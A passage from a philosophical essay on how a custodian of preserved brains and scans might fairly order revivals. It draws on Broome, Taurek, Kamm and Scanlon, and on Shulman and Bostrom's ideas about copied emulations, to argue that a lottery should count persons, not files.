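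The British philosopher John Broome gave an influential account of why a lottery can be fair. He distinguished a person's claim to a good, which is a duty owed to that person, from other reasons to give it to them. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If people have equal claims and there isn't enough for everyone, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance. On this view, the granddaughter's joy is a reason to revive her grandfather, but it doesn't strengthen his claim. Broome also accepted that fairness can be outweighed, so a custodian doesn't have to hold a lottery in an emergency such as a leaking container.

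The custodian could give people with somewhat stronger claims a better chance without guaranteeing that they go first. If each of the 400 with living relatives had two tickets in the draw for the first year's 100 places and everyone else had one, the 400 would get about eight places instead of four. But the custodian would have to explain why their claims were twice as strong, and having living relatives doesn't explain it.

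John Taurek, an American philosopher, argued in 1977 that we have no general duty to save the larger number. Suppose one man needs all of a scarce drug, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives all six an even chance. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths, and that each of the five stands to lose no more than the one man would. His view matters to the archive when some people cost more to revive than others. If the money for repairing one brain could revive five people as emulations, Taurek's view would allow a coin toss, while most people would say the five should come first. When costs are equal, his view doesn't affect the order of the queue, because 100 people wake each year whoever they are.

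A common reply to Taurek, associated with Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, starts with one person on each side, which everyone agrees is a tie. If a second person joins one side and it is still a tie, they can reasonably complain that their life made no difference to the decision. Taurek could answer that a coin toss gives them the same chance as everyone else. It is still hard to accept that a custodian with enough money for 500 revivals could toss a coin and carry out only 100. But if the number of people matters, the custodian has to know how to count them.

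### One man with 10,001 files

Suppose a software fault makes 10,000 extra copies of one man's scan. The archive now holds 20,000 records but still only 10,000 people. If the custodian draws 100 files at random for the year's 100 places, about 50 will be his. If the custodian runs all of them, half of the places go to men who remember the same life, and the queue grows from 100 years to 200. If the custodian runs only the first of his copies and leaves the other places they drew empty, he is still almost certain to wake in the first year, while everyone else's chance of waking that year falls from 1% to 0.5%.

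If the lottery counts persons, a man with several files has one ticket and a 1% chance in the first year, like everyone else. The archive can apply this rule without settling whether an emulation would be the man who died. If he is dormant, each file is a way to wake the same man. If the files only describe a possible new person, that person has no claim yet, and copying the files doesn't create one. A woman whose brain is in one container and whose scan is on a disk should also have one ticket, so the archive's index must show which records come from the same person.

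A lottery that counted files would also invite cheating, because a rich client could buy thousands of copies. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves, countries would change their constitutions to stop them from winning elections with "voting-clones". The person who made the copies might, for example, have to share one vote with them. A state that gave each copy a basic income could also soon run out of money.

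Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is much better than any human at turning resources into wellbeing, and they list ease of copying among the ways to become one. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this confuses one individual's stronger claim with the combined claims of many. The archive should remember this objection, because having more files doesn't make the man's claim to revival any stronger than Ruth's. At most, copying could produce more people with ordinary claims, and only if the copies have lived.

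Suppose he had run all 10,000 copies for a year before pausing them. Each would have a year of memories that the others lack, and might expect to wake. The archive couldn't treat them as spare files, but if it gave them all tickets in the original draw, his copies would hold half the tickets. Shulman and Bostrom mention that if people could reproduce very quickly, prospective parents could be required to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. An archive could likewise require anyone who makes running copies to pay for the copies' upkeep and for extra revival places.

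If he made the copies without paying, they aren't to blame and nobody should delete them. But each began a separate life only when he started to run it, so each can join the queue from that date, behind everyone already waiting. Ruth would then keep her place, even if all 10,000 copies had each other to speak for them and she had nobody.
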